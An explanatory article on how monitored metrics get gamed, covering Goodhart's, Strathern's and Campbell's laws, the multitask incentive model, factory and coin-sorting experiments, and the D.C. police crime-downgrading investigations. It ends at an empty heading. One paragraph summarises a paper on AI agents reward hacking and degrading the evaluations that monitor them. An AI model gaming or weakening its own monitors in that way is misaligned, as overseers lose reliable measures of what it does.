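# Gaming of Monitored Metrics: How Behaviour Moves Out of View and How Monitoring Can Detect It

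## What a monitored metric is and how it can improve while conduct does not

A monitored metric is a number computed from a monitoring system's records and used to judge people, teams or systems. Examples include hospital waiting times, police crime counts and school test scores. Once an organisation attaches reward, penalty or reputation to the metric, it also becomes a target, and the people it concerns have a reason to improve the number for its own sake. They may do this by changing their conduct, which here means what they do whether or not anyone records it. They may also game the metric, which means improving it in ways that do not serve the purpose for which the organisation chose it.

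Suppose a firm scans its staff's messages for abuse. Software flags suspect messages, reviewers confirm or dismiss them, and each manager receives a monthly count of confirmed cases. After a year the count has halved. Staff may have stopped abusing one another, or they may have moved the abuse to their own phones, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. Nobody at the firm can tell which from the count alone. If the count keeps falling, the firm will end up with a clean metric, meaning one that shows few or no problems, whatever the underlying conduct.

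### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Writers on this problem usually cite one of three statements, often as if they were interchangeable. The best known comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked the economist Charles Goodhart to find out whether the amount of money people hold was predictably related to incomes and interest rates. He found a fairly stable relation, and the Bank used his work as one argument for lifting its controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, though it held for a narrower measure. In his memoir, *Whither Now?*, Goodhart attributes much of this breakdown to the banks, which were now competing hard for deposits. At one point some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it straight back in a bank, which increased the measured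 amount of money without anyone producing or buying more. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart (1975) based a remark on that pattern in *Problems of monetary management*, a paper for a conference in Sydney. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) still use the same wording in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*.

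Goodhart's claim is about the relation between a number that a central bank can measure and a state of the economy that it cannot observe directly. In the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, Davies defends this reading against looser versions of the claim. A thermostat targets the room temperature it measures, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is working. Davies concludes that a target should be the thing one cares about, not something one believes to be related to it. This is sound advice, but the firm already cares about abuse and counts it, and still sees only the abuse that enters its records. A smallpox campaign would have the same problem if district officers lost their jobs for reporting cases. Davies accepts that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart described.

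*A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* reproduces a different objection, by the economist Noah Smith. Populations that wash their hands more have less communicable disease, and this remained true when governments began to press people to wash. Smith takes this to refute Goodhart's sentence. It seems fairer to say that the example shows why the sentence needs the words "tend to". Washing hands prevents disease, so pressing people to wash more also reduces disease.

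The most quoted version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on audit in British universities, and according to McIntyre (2000) it follows an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin. Strathern gives the example of examinations, which distinguish less between students the more everyone expects a good result. Her claim is about the usefulness of the measure, and it can hold even when nobody cheats. If every student works harder and gets top marks, the marks no longer rank the students, although the students have learned more.

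The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a broader claim. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that he arguably has precedence over Goodhart. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Campbell proposed what he called "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

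Campbell's police example shows how pressure on a metric can corrupt both the number and the work it measures. Some American forces came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only once they had solved the case, and outsiders could hardly check because there was no independent record of complaints. Campbell also cited Jerome Skolnick's study of policing, in which burglars who were caught got lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to. Skolnick believed that many were confessing to crimes they had not committed. Here the pressure to clear cases changed who was punished and for what. Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and did not estimate how common or how large such effects are.

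The three statements therefore raise different worries about the message-scanning firm. On Goodhart's account, the number of flagged messages may have tracked abuse quite well until managers became accountable for it, when the relationship broke down. On Strathern's, the count no longer distinguishes well-run teams from badly run ones. Campbell would add that the workplace may have got worse, for instance because supervisors now discourage complaints. In *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, the blogger alexwlchan reasonably suspects that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell's law.

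### The count as a product of three numbers

A simple piece of bookkeeping separates the ways in which the firm's count can fall. Let N be the number of relevant acts in a period, seen or unseen: in the firm, every abusive act that it set out to reduce. Coverage, s, is the share of those acts that falls where the metric looks, meaning within its kinds of act, times, places and channels. The recording rate, r, is the share of covered acts that software or people enter in the record as counting towards the metric. The recorded count M is then

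M = N × s × r

This is true by definition as long as every entry corresponds to a real act. (If the software also flags harmless jokes, those come on top, and better software will lower the count with no change in anyone's behaviour.)

Suppose staff commit 200 abusive acts in a month. With s = 0.8, the scanner covers 160 of them, and with r = 0.75, the software and reviewers record 120. A year later staff again commit 200, but s has fallen to 0.5 and r to 0.6, so the scanner covers 100 acts and the software and reviewers record 60. The metric has halved, although conduct has not changed, because the effects of the two drops multiply. The drop in coverage alone would have reduced the count to 75, and the drop in recording alone to 96.

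A firm would report the same 60 if abuse had really halved while s and r kept their old values, or if abuse had risen to 300 while s fell to 0.4 and r to 0.5. The metric can also hide an improvement. If abuse falls to 160 and s stays at 0.8, but staff become readier to report abuse and r rises to 0.95, the count rises slightly to about 122 and the firm appears to have made no progress. Campbell made the same point about crime figures, where for many offences a change in the rate reflects a change in what the police are doing. The firm observes only M, so to tell these cases apart it needs an estimate of N from another source, such as an audit or an anonymous survey.

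Most kinds of gaming that lower a count work through either s or r.

| What people do | In the message-scanning firm | What falls |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassify records or leave them out | A reviewer marks an insult as banter | r |
| Switch to conduct that the metric does not count | A manager stops sending insults and leaves a colleague out of meetings | s |
| Behave well only while watched | Staff hold back in the weeks when they know the scanner is running | s |
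| Move into an unlogged channel, one that leaves no record the monitor can read | A team takes its chat to a private phone app | s |

The boundary between s and r is not always clear. A deliberately misspelled insult sent through a scanned channel is outside coverage if we treat the scanner as searching for listed words, but covered and unrecorded if we treat it as reading messages. The product of s and r is the same either way.

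Displacement occurs when s falls because conduct has moved from what the metric covers to what it does not. Goodhart's money figures were open to this too. McIntyre quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets", which need not fall within the definition of money that the central bank is watching. But s can also fall because the people under observation weaken the monitor. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI agents, makes a similar distinction. In its "Goodhart regime", the evaluation stays fixed and the agent shifts effort towards whatever the evaluation covers, much as in economists' models of employees with several tasks. In its "Campbell regime", the agent's own behaviour reduces what the evaluation effectively covers. Widening a fixed monitor can help, but the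 paper conjectures that a capable enough agent might degrade the monitor faster than its owner can extend it.

### Metrics that are meant to rise

Many targets reward a higher number, such as cases handled, pupils' scores or training sessions held. The usual way to game such a metric is to pad it. If the firm also counts managers' conversations with staff about respectful behaviour, and managers log the 40 they held plus 25 that never took place, the count is 65. The identity then needs an extra term for false entries.

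Hennessy and Goodhart model scoring systems of the kind lenders use, writing each observed value as the true value plus some amount of manipulation. People manipulate until a little more would cost them more than it gains. When the cost grows with the square of the manipulation, the amount of manipulation equals the weight the score places on the metric, divided by a cost factor. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the manipulation and quadruples the resulting error in the score, because twice the manipulation counts twice as much. The model assumes that the scorer knows the costs, which a real employer rarely does, but greater weight plausibly leads to more manipulation well outside lending too.

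A metric can be padded with accurate entries. According to research on Soviet industry that Campbell cites, a nail factory would make its largest nails if its target was total weight, and its smallest if its target was the number of items. The nails were real, but the economy went short of the other sizes. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay was to depend on gains in pupils' test scores taught the answers to items that would appear on the final test. The scores rose but became a poor measure of what the pupils knew in general.

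### Improvement without gaming

A metric can also improve for reasons other than gaming, including real reform. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, criticised the targets in England's public health service for resting on the assumptions that a part can stand for the whole and that gaming does not matter. Yet Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, judged that the same regime worked because it focused managers on waiting times, which fell "sharply and steadily". These views are compatible, because targets can change conduct and invite gaming in the same hospitals in the same year. But since waiting times were themselves the target, their fall does not prove reform without other evidence.

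Regression to the mean is easier to overlook. Suppose the firm's count is usually around 120 but jumps to 170 one month, and managers respond with a campaign. The next month's count will probably be closer to 120 even if the campaign has no effect, because the jump was partly bad luck. Campbell mentions rumours of education programmes that exploited this by admitting only the pupils with the lowest scores on a first test. Some of those pupils would have scored low because they had a bad day, and their later scores would rise without any teaching.

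A change of definition can move a number overnight. During the Vietnam War the American military replaced its inflated estimates of enemy casualties with a count of bodies left on the battlefield, a stricter standard that was bound to miss some deaths. A drop in reported casualties at the changeover would have revealed nothing about the fighting. (Campbell goes on to argue that the body count then became a goal in its own right, and he links it to the massacre at My Lai.)

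Chance matters most when counts are small. If incidents occur independently, a count that averages 120 typically varies by about 11 (the square root of 120) in either direction, so a fall to 60 is very unlikely to be chance. Chance could easily explain a fall from 12 to 6, although that is also a halving. Real counts vary more than this calculation suggests because abuse tends to come in bursts, as when one quarrel produces ten messages.

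### Gaming without bad intent

Gaming is defined by how the metric improves, regardless of motive. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in work. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help. An interviewer who did this may well have believed that placing people was the job, since the office had told them so. The Texarkana contractors similarly argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test and that they had delivered it. In the firm, a team may move its conversations to a phone app because the app is more convenient, and s falls just as it would if the team were trying to hide them.

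Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways in which a metric and a goal can diverge, and only the kind they call adversarial depends on someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. *A New Morality of Attainment* illustrates another kind with doctors judged on how comfortable their patients were. Even doctors who mean no harm can respond by prescribing painkillers more freely, which makes patients comfortable but may also leave more of them addicted.

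The people who run the monitoring may have their own reasons to accept a misleading improvement. Goodhart observes in his encyclopedia entry that authorities often want to show they have met a target they set, so they may not intervene when they see the regulated party manipulating the outcome. A personnel director who has promised the board less abuse has a similar reason to accept the halved count without asking how many teams now talk on their phones.

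## Why people shift effort when one part of their work is measured

A reviewer in the message-scanning firm has to get through the day's flagged messages and think about the hard ones, where an apparent insult may be a joke between friends. The firm can easily count the messages she handles, but it can hardly tell how much thought she gave them. If it pays her by the message, she will probably handle more and think less about each, even if she is honest, and some real abuse will pass as banter.

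### The multitask model

The standard economic account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier models of incentive pay usually gave the worker a single task. In those models, a stronger incentive leads to more work, and its main drawback is that the worker's income depends more on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks and pointed out that incentive pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills in the test.

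In a two-task version of the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into task a and how much into task b. The combined effort places a burden on the worker, such as tiredness or lost time. The employer sees an imperfect measure of a and nothing of b, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured unit of a. The worker increases effort on each task until the added burden of one more unit would equal the gain from it.

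A bonus on a draws effort away from b when the two tasks are substitutes, meaning that doing more of a makes each further unit of b harder for the worker. Tasks that compete for the same hours are usually substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also drop the common assumption that nobody works without a bonus, because a worker who put no effort into b before the bonus would have none to withdraw.

Let a be the number of messages the reviewer handles and b the care she takes, both in convenient units. Suppose her cost of effort is

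½(a² + b²) + ½ab

where the last term makes the tasks substitutes. She also cares about doing both parts of the job well, and this is worth 3 to her per unit of each. On a flat wage she stops where the cost of one more unit equals 3 for both tasks:

a + ½b = 3 and b + ½a = 3, so a = b = 2

Now the firm adds a bonus of 1 per unit of a. The first condition becomes a + ½b = 4 and the second is unchanged, which gives a = 10/3 and b = 4/3. The metric has risen by two thirds and care has fallen by a third. If a unit of care is worth twice as much to the firm as a unit of messages, the total value of her work, a + 2b, is 6 both before and after the bonus.

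This leaves the firm worse off. The burden of the reviewer's effort has risen by 8/3, while her satisfaction from the work has risen by only 2. The firm can cut her fixed wage to recover most of the bonus, but her total pay must still rise by 2/3 to keep her as content as before, and the firm gets nothing in return.

### Why a flat wage can be the best contract

In this example each extra unit of a costs half a unit of b. A small bonus is therefore worth paying if care is worth less than twice as much as messages, and harmful if it is worth more. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general formula for the best bonus when the employer cannot measure b at all:

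best bonus = (Bₐ − B_b × C_ab / C_bb) / (1 + ρσ² × (Cₐₐ − C_ab² / C_bb))

Here Bₐ and B_b are the values to the employer of one more unit of tasks a and b. Cₐₐ and C_bb are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises as the worker does more of it, and C_ab is the rate at which doing more of one task raises the marginal cost of the other. ρ is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in measuring a.

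For the reviewer, Bₐ = 1, B_b = 2, C_ab = ½ and C_bb = 1, so the top line is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the firm counts messages perfectly. If care were worth only as much as messages, the top line would be ½, and with perfect measurement the firm should pay a bonus of ½, which is half of what a unit of messages is worth to it. Measurement error would lower the bonus further if the reviewer dislikes risk. If care were worth three times as much as messages, the formula would give a negative bonus, in effect a charge for each message handled. But a reviewer can usually make her count look smaller without any loss to herself, and then the firm can do no better than a flat wage.

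Holmstrom and Milgrom give a starker version of the argument, about building contractors. A homeowner could offer a bonus for finishing on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose the contractor finds attention to one task no harder than attention to another, and the job is worthless to the homeowner if the unmeasured part is neglected entirely. Then any bonus for speed, however small, draws all the contractor's attention to speed. On a fixed price, the contractor is still willing to do a certain amount of work and has no reason to favour one task, so can divide the work as the homeowner wishes. The best contract of this type therefore contains no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. No real contractor is quite this responsive, but the argument may help to explain why penalties for lateness are uncommon in home remodelling and common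 in commercial building, where buyers can better specify and check quality.

Other pay arrangements fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that McDonald's and Burger King at the time owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees, who benefit if the restaurant gains value, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. Managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit, which kept them from chasing sales at the expense of the restaurant's long-term value. This evidence is indirect, because it shows only that companies choose contracts as if they expected effort to shift, and the contracts could have other explanations.

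### When effort does not shift

Effort does not move away from b if doing either task makes the other easier. A reviewer who reads more messages may learn a team's slang and find its hard cases easier to judge. In the example, the last term of the cost then becomes −½ab. The reviewer chooses a = b = 6 on a flat wage, and the bonus raises a to 22/3 and b to 20/3. If neither task affects how hard the other is, the bonus raises a from 3 to 4 and leaves b at 3.

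Strong intrinsic motives also help, though in this version of the model they do not remove the shift. The bonus lowers b by 2/3 of a unit however much the reviewer cares about her work. If each unit of either task were worth 30 to her instead of 3, b would fall from 20 to 19⅓, a loss of about 3% instead of a third. A reviewer who refuses to go below a fixed standard of care, whatever the pay, would not shift any effort once she was at that standard.

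### Surrogation

Intrinsic motives may themselves change once an organisation starts measuring work. Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers lose sight of the goal behind a measure and act as though the measure were the goal. A manager who wants satisfied customers and sees a survey score every week may come to think of the score as customer satisfaction. In an experiment, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012, *Lost in Translation*) found that people were more prone to surrogation when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several.

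Surrogation differs from the shift in the multitask model, where the reviewer knows that care matters but gives up some of it for the bonus. Under surrogation, she comes to believe that her job is to clear messages and no longer sees a trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that the value she places on a unit of care falls from 3 to 2. With the bonus in place, she now chooses a = 4 and b = 0. The metric is double its original level, and the value of her work has dropped from 6 to 4. If the firm notices and cancels the bonus, she settles at a = 8/3 and b = 2/3, which is again worth 4. Cancelling the bonus undoes the shift in effort it caused but does not restore her interest in careful judgement.

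When workers mistake the measure for the goal, the shift in effort is harder to find by asking them. Someone who has knowingly cut corners can admit it in an anonymous survey, but these workers will sincerely report that the work is going well.

### Piece rates and quality in Chinese factories

Experiments on effort shifting need to measure the neglected task without the workers knowing. Hong, Hossain and colleagues did this in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), at five factories in Fujian, China, that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing, and the factories recorded how much each one produced. Managers normally inspected at most 5% of the output and did not trace defects to individuals. During the experiment, hired inspectors secretly checked every unit and noted who had made it.

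After a baseline period of several hours, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% above normal output. The bonus came to roughly 40% of base pay. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. In the next round, the two groups switched conditions.

Output rose by about 26% over the baseline with the bonus and by about 9% with the encouraging letter alone. The average defect rate (defects as a share of all the mistakes a worker could have made) was 0.9% at baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Hong and colleagues also report that the bonus raised defects by 72%, but this figure calls for some caution because a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, so they had to add a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms. They say the size of this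 number does not affect their results, but the raw rates are easier to interpret.

The workers traded quality for quantity, as the theory predicts, but the factories probably still gained. Assuming each unit has one chance of a defect, the raw rates work out to over twenty extra units for every extra defect. The bonus would harm the firm only if a defect cost more than those units were worth after paying the bonus. A defect is unlikely to cost that much if it is only a badly packed clock, though it quite possibly could if an alarm fails to sound.

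The trade-off appeared only among workers on a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised their output by 29% compared with the letter, but their defects also clearly rose. Workers already on piece rates increased output by less than 4%, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already close to their limit. So an organisation is most likely to see effort shift when it first ties a reward to a metric, and a later increase in the same reward may have less effect.

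Earlier studies had found weaker trade-offs or none, and Hong and colleagues think this is because workers in those studies knew that someone could see the unrewarded part of their work. The windscreen fitters in a study of piece rates, for example, had to redo faulty installations at their own cost. When an economics journal paid its referees for meeting deadlines, they became faster. The quality of their recommendations, which the editor could link to them by name, did not suffer, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. An employer who cannot reward a task may therefore be able to keep workers from neglecting it by letting them know that someone sees it.

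### Monitoring that spills over to other duties

The employer in Hong's factories added a reward, whereas Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, studied penalties for poor work. They hired 91 students in Germany to identify the value and country of origin of 780 euro coins, worth about €115. The students took the coins home in four boxes and agreed on a time to return them the next day. The researchers recorded whether students did the job badly, returned the coins late or stole any.

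One group received €20 with no checks. The other two groups knew that someone would check one of their four boxes, chosen at random. In the lenient group, a student with more than 10 mistakes in that box lost €1. In the strict group, more than 2 mistakes cost €15.

| | No checks | Lenient checks | Strict checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Students with at most 2 mistakes | 37% | 40% | 35% |
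| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Belot and Schröder conclude that monitoring improved the work only when the penalty was large. They put the improvement at 40%, although the averages imply about a third. Even that is uncertain, because some students made very many mistakes and others almost none. As a result, the gap of 3.3 between the two averages is smaller than its standard error, which works out at about 3.6. The evidence on punctuality is stronger. Students in both monitored groups were about 35 percentage points more likely to return late than those in the group without checks.

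The multitask model can explain some of the lateness, because careful work takes time. It does not explain the lateness of the lenient group, who worked no longer and no better than the unmonitored students but were late as often as the strict group. Belot and Schröder believe that the students resented the distrust and retaliated by being late because lateness carried no fine and feels much less wrong than theft. This is plausible, but monitored students also had to come back another day for the rest of their pay, and some of their resentment may have been about the extra trip.

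Employers need a different remedy for each mechanism. If workers are short of time, a smaller reward or more hours should restore effort on the neglected task. If they feel insulted, weaker penalties will not help, because the students reacted to being checked, and a €1 penalty reduced their punctuality as much as a €15 one.

### Whether monitoring improves conduct overall

Monitoring can also reduce misconduct. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin and colleagues (2002) varied the audit rate at call centres where staff could raise their pay by reporting unsuccessful calls as successful. A significant fraction of the staff cheated more when they saw fewer audits, consistent with weighing the gain against the risk. A substantial proportion did not respond to the change at all. Whether people responded was related to how well they thought the employer treated them. If Belot and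 Schröder are right, those whose cheating did not depend on audits might take offence at being audited and become careless about something else.

*The Invisible Eye?* reports that call-centre workers scored higher on call quality when electronic assessments were closer together. The scores came from the same kind of assessment that the workers knew about, so they cannot show whether unassessed parts of the job also improved.

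Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, disagree about whether monitoring improves performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, cite one by Backhaus (2019) that found a positive relationship. Their own meta-analysis of 70 samples found almost no correlation between electronic monitoring and performance (−0.01). Monitoring was associated with slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more stress (0.11) and counterproductive behaviour (0.09), which includes loafing, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating colleagues.

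The last correlation, 0.09, is small and accounts for less than 1% of the variation between workers. It also doesn't show that monitoring causes bad behaviour, since employers may monitor more where staff already misbehave. Siegel and colleagues cite individual studies that found less counterproductive behaviour under monitoring and others that found more.

Monitoring can have large effects in particular workplaces even when its average effect on performance is near zero. If it improves the part of a job that the employer counts and harms another part, a study that measures only the first will show a gain, and one that measures only the second will show a loss. Pooling these studies could give an average near zero even though people had changed their work considerably.

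How employers monitor seems to matter as well. In an earlier version of *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), titled *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, and that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not increase performance. Siegel and colleagues add that performance targets may worsen monitoring's effects on stress and satisfaction. But they also cite a study in which airline captains saved more fuel when they had a definite target, so targets that put workers under pressure can also make monitoring effective at improving what it measures.

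## Changing the count: reclassified records and padded activity

The factory workers and coin sorters changed how they worked. People can also change a metric without changing the work, either by lowering the recording rate r, as some nursing homes have done with false diagnoses, or by padding a number that is meant to rise.

### How an incident becomes a crime figure

Four investigations in 2025 and 2026 examined whether police in Washington, D.C. had been lowering r. The Metropolitan Police Department publishes daily counts for nine categories of offence, including homicide, robbery, burglary, theft and assault with a dangerous weapon. Commanders also answer for these numbers internally. Since 2002 the department has used elements of Compstat, a system the New York police developed to hold commanders to account for crime in their areas.

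The city's Inspector General described how an incident becomes a statistic in *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). An officer writes an incident report and classifies the offence under the D.C. criminal code. A sergeant or lieutenant reviews the report, and for some offences a watch commander or specialist branch also reviews it. Once a supervisor approves the report, its data goes into the public website and the daily crime reports. Each incident is counted once, under its most serious offence.

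The FBI follows different rules for the same city. It counts victims instead of incidents, includes cases from other agencies such as the transit police, and uses its own definitions. An attack with pepper spray, for example, may be a simple assault in the city's figures and an aggravated assault in the FBI's. For 2025, the city reports 126 homicides and the FBI reports 116, and the Inspector General considers both numbers correct. So a gap between two official series is not in itself a sign of gaming.

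A crime can drop out of the public count at several points along this path. Someone may log several events as one. In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to record three calls under one number, thinking they concerned a single event. The calls concerned three different burglaries, and the police recorded them correctly only because the dispatcher questioned the instruction. Staff told the inspectors that such cases are uncommon, and this one seems to have been an honest mistake. At the scene, the officer may choose a lesser offence, or a superior may suggest one over the phone. A supervisor can send a report back for changes. Even after approval, users with the right permissions could change the offence in the records system without a second approval, and the system did not notify the officer who wrote the report.

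Many offences lie just outside the nine categories, so giving an incident a lesser label can remove it from the count for the more serious offence. Police can record a burglary as unlawful entry, or a theft as "taking property without right". This lowers r and leaves s unchanged, since the metric still covers burglary.

### What the House majority alleged and the minority answered

In August 2025 President Trump took temporary control of the Washington, D.C., police department and sent in the National Guard, citing a crime emergency, although the department's figures showed crime falling. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee began to investigate whether the department had manipulated the figures. They interviewed the seven serving district commanders and one the department had suspended.

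*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff, mainly alleges that the police chief, Pamela Smith, put so much pressure on commanders over the public crime figures that they lowered classifications to protect themselves. Commanders described briefings five days a week, two in person and three by video, at which Smith berated those whose numbers had risen. One had to explain a spree of about 13 robberies in front of colleagues and felt treated like the culprit. Another recalled that a colleague could not explain why Smith had not heard sooner about a fight at a school. Smith reportedly said she would rather he made something up, and transferred him the next day.

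Commanders also testified that Smith required them to tell their superiors about any crime that would affect the public figures before anyone classified it. One, Commander A in the published extracts, had reported a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon. An executive assistant chief sent word back that it was "endangerment with a firearm", a recently created offence that does not appear in the daily figures, and A recorded it that way. Commander B described reading reports of people who came home to find the door open and the television gone, which officers had classified as unlawful entry and theft. Theft is one of the public categories, so these incidents probably still appeared in the public figures, but not as burglaries.

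Five days later the committee's Democrats published a response based on the same interviews, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). Commander D said they had not been pressured to downgrade offences, and Commander F answered "no" when asked about indirect pressure to use the newer, intermediate offences more often. Several commanders said they needed accurate data to know where to send officers. Commander B said a district that hid its crime would lose resources to other districts.

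The Democratic staff also stressed that classifications change for good reasons. Witnesses withdraw their accounts, or a camera shows that an event did not happen as first reported. An intermediate offence also does not always replace a more serious one. Commander D thought that most cases now recorded as endangerment with a firearm would previously have been recorded as unlawful discharge, a lesser offence. If so, the new label made these records more serious and did not reduce the assault figures.

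Both staffs had strong political reasons to read the interviews as they did, and according to the Democrats the majority has not released the full transcripts. Still, much of the testimony is compatible. Commander A, for example, said that superiors had directed the department to misuse the endangerment label, but also that reclassification is often routine and that crime was well below its 2023 level. The Democrats' claim, in a heading, that commanders "were not directed" to manipulate data is harder to reconcile with A's account of the shooting. The majority's evidence of actual misclassification rests on a few remembered cases.

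### What investigators found in the reports themselves

Two other investigations examined incident reports. Federal prosecutors in the office of Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for D.C., reviewed nearly 6,000 reports and concluded that misclassification had made the statistics "artificially lower", according to Fox News. A draft of their findings leaked in December 2025. According to the House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff's summary of the draft, the prosecutors found only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. They also found ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified that way. These numbers give little support to the claim that police were hiding armed assaults on a large scale, although they do not cover burglary or theft.

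The evidence on theft is stronger. In spring 2026 the department's internal affairs investigation produced a 554-page report, which has not been published but which reporters obtained. According to The Washington Times (2026), Captain George Donigian downgraded 360 theft reports to taking property without right. He admitted to investigators that he had improperly labelled crimes as less severe, and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment" at the crime briefings. Michael Pulliam, the suspended commander whose case had prompted the investigation, reclassified 157 offences and said he did so to make the records more accurate.

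Donigian's admission makes his 360 cases the best evidence of deliberate downgrading in the affair. Pulliam's 157 are more ambiguous, since a conscientious commander would also correct reports. It would help to know how many of his changes made an offence more serious, because honest mistakes should understate some offences and overstate others. Estimating the error in the city's crime rate from either figure would also require the total number of offences in the same places and months.

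Investigators also found that the Seventh District often misclassified burglaries and assaults with a dangerous weapon. A lieutenant told them that "everyone knew" the district was falsifying its records and that this explained its fall in crime. That is one officer's opinion, and it seems inconsistent with the small number of misclassified assaults in the prosecutors' draft. The prosecutors may have sampled different reports or judged borderline cases differently.

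Smith resigned in December 2025. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* reports that she has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics and did not speak to the internal investigators, who did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. But they concluded that her treatment of subordinates had harmed the department. When a chief punishes officers for bad numbers, they can work out for themselves which classifications will avoid trouble at the next briefing, so investigators may find no order to misclassify crimes.

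In May 2026 the department served 13 officers with termination notices, and the House committee subpoenaed the internal report, according to Axios' *Comer subpoenas D.C. police for crime data manipulation report* (2026). Newsday reported that by July, 11 of the 13 were on administrative leave and two had left. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges.

### What the Inspector General found

Mayor Muriel Bowser had asked the Inspector General in December 2025 to examine the allegations. Because others were already doing so, the inspectors instead assessed whether the department had adequate safeguards against misclassification. They reviewed records from 2015 to 2025, rode along with patrols and held 30 voluntary interviews. They did not test whether the crime figures published in those years were accurate, so their findings of a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" concern the controls and do not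 establish whether the figures were right or wrong.

Until about 2013 the department had a Staff Review Unit, whose civilians and limited-duty officers checked whether the offence on each report matched the officer's narrative. They worked outside the patrol chain of command and could send reports back. When officers, sergeants and reviewers disagreed, a coordinator in the unit made the final decision. The department disbanded the unit while changing its records system and did not replace it, although two standing orders still gave the unit duties when the inspectors arrived. After the unit closed, district commanders and their supervisors were responsible for the checking, but they were busy and were themselves judged on the numbers.

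Controls over who could change a record were also weak. The department knew who held accounts in its records system, Mark43, but had no document setting out which permissions each job required. Some staff needed to edit approved reports to correct entries for the FBI. Mark43 logged every edit, but no unit routinely read the logs. An officer could therefore reclassify a theft as something else after the report was approved, and nobody would ordinarily look at the logged change.

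The department did not systematically track how often supervisors rejected reports, how often classifications were corrected or which errors recurred. The inspectors sampled 107 rejected reports from 2021 to 2025. Supervisors had sent back 66 of them, or 62%, because the narrative or other required information was missing or inadequate. This looks like ordinary carelessness in a system that let officers submit blank fields. In 13 cases the supervisor gave no reason. Some of those may have been requests to change the offence, but no one can tell from the record. The sample would also miss downgrades that superiors settled by phone before the officer wrote anything, as in Commander A's account.

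Some interviewees told the D.C. Office of the Inspector General that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the crime trends those supervisors expected or wanted. The office did not estimate how often this happened, and people who volunteer for interviews may not be typical of the force. Staff also said they had no reliable way to raise suspicions anonymously. The department's risk managers had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting, even after outside investigations began.

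The department accepted all five of the Inspector General's recommendations and is setting up a new office to review reports, which it expects to be fully running by the start of 2027. It declined to compare emergency calls with the resulting crime reports, arguing that operators do not classify calls under the criminal code and that officers at the scene often judge an incident differently. The Inspector General agreed that differences are normal but asked the department to reconsider. Reviewers who read only crime reports can find mislabelled burglaries but not those that nobody wrote up.

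### Did crime fall in Washington?

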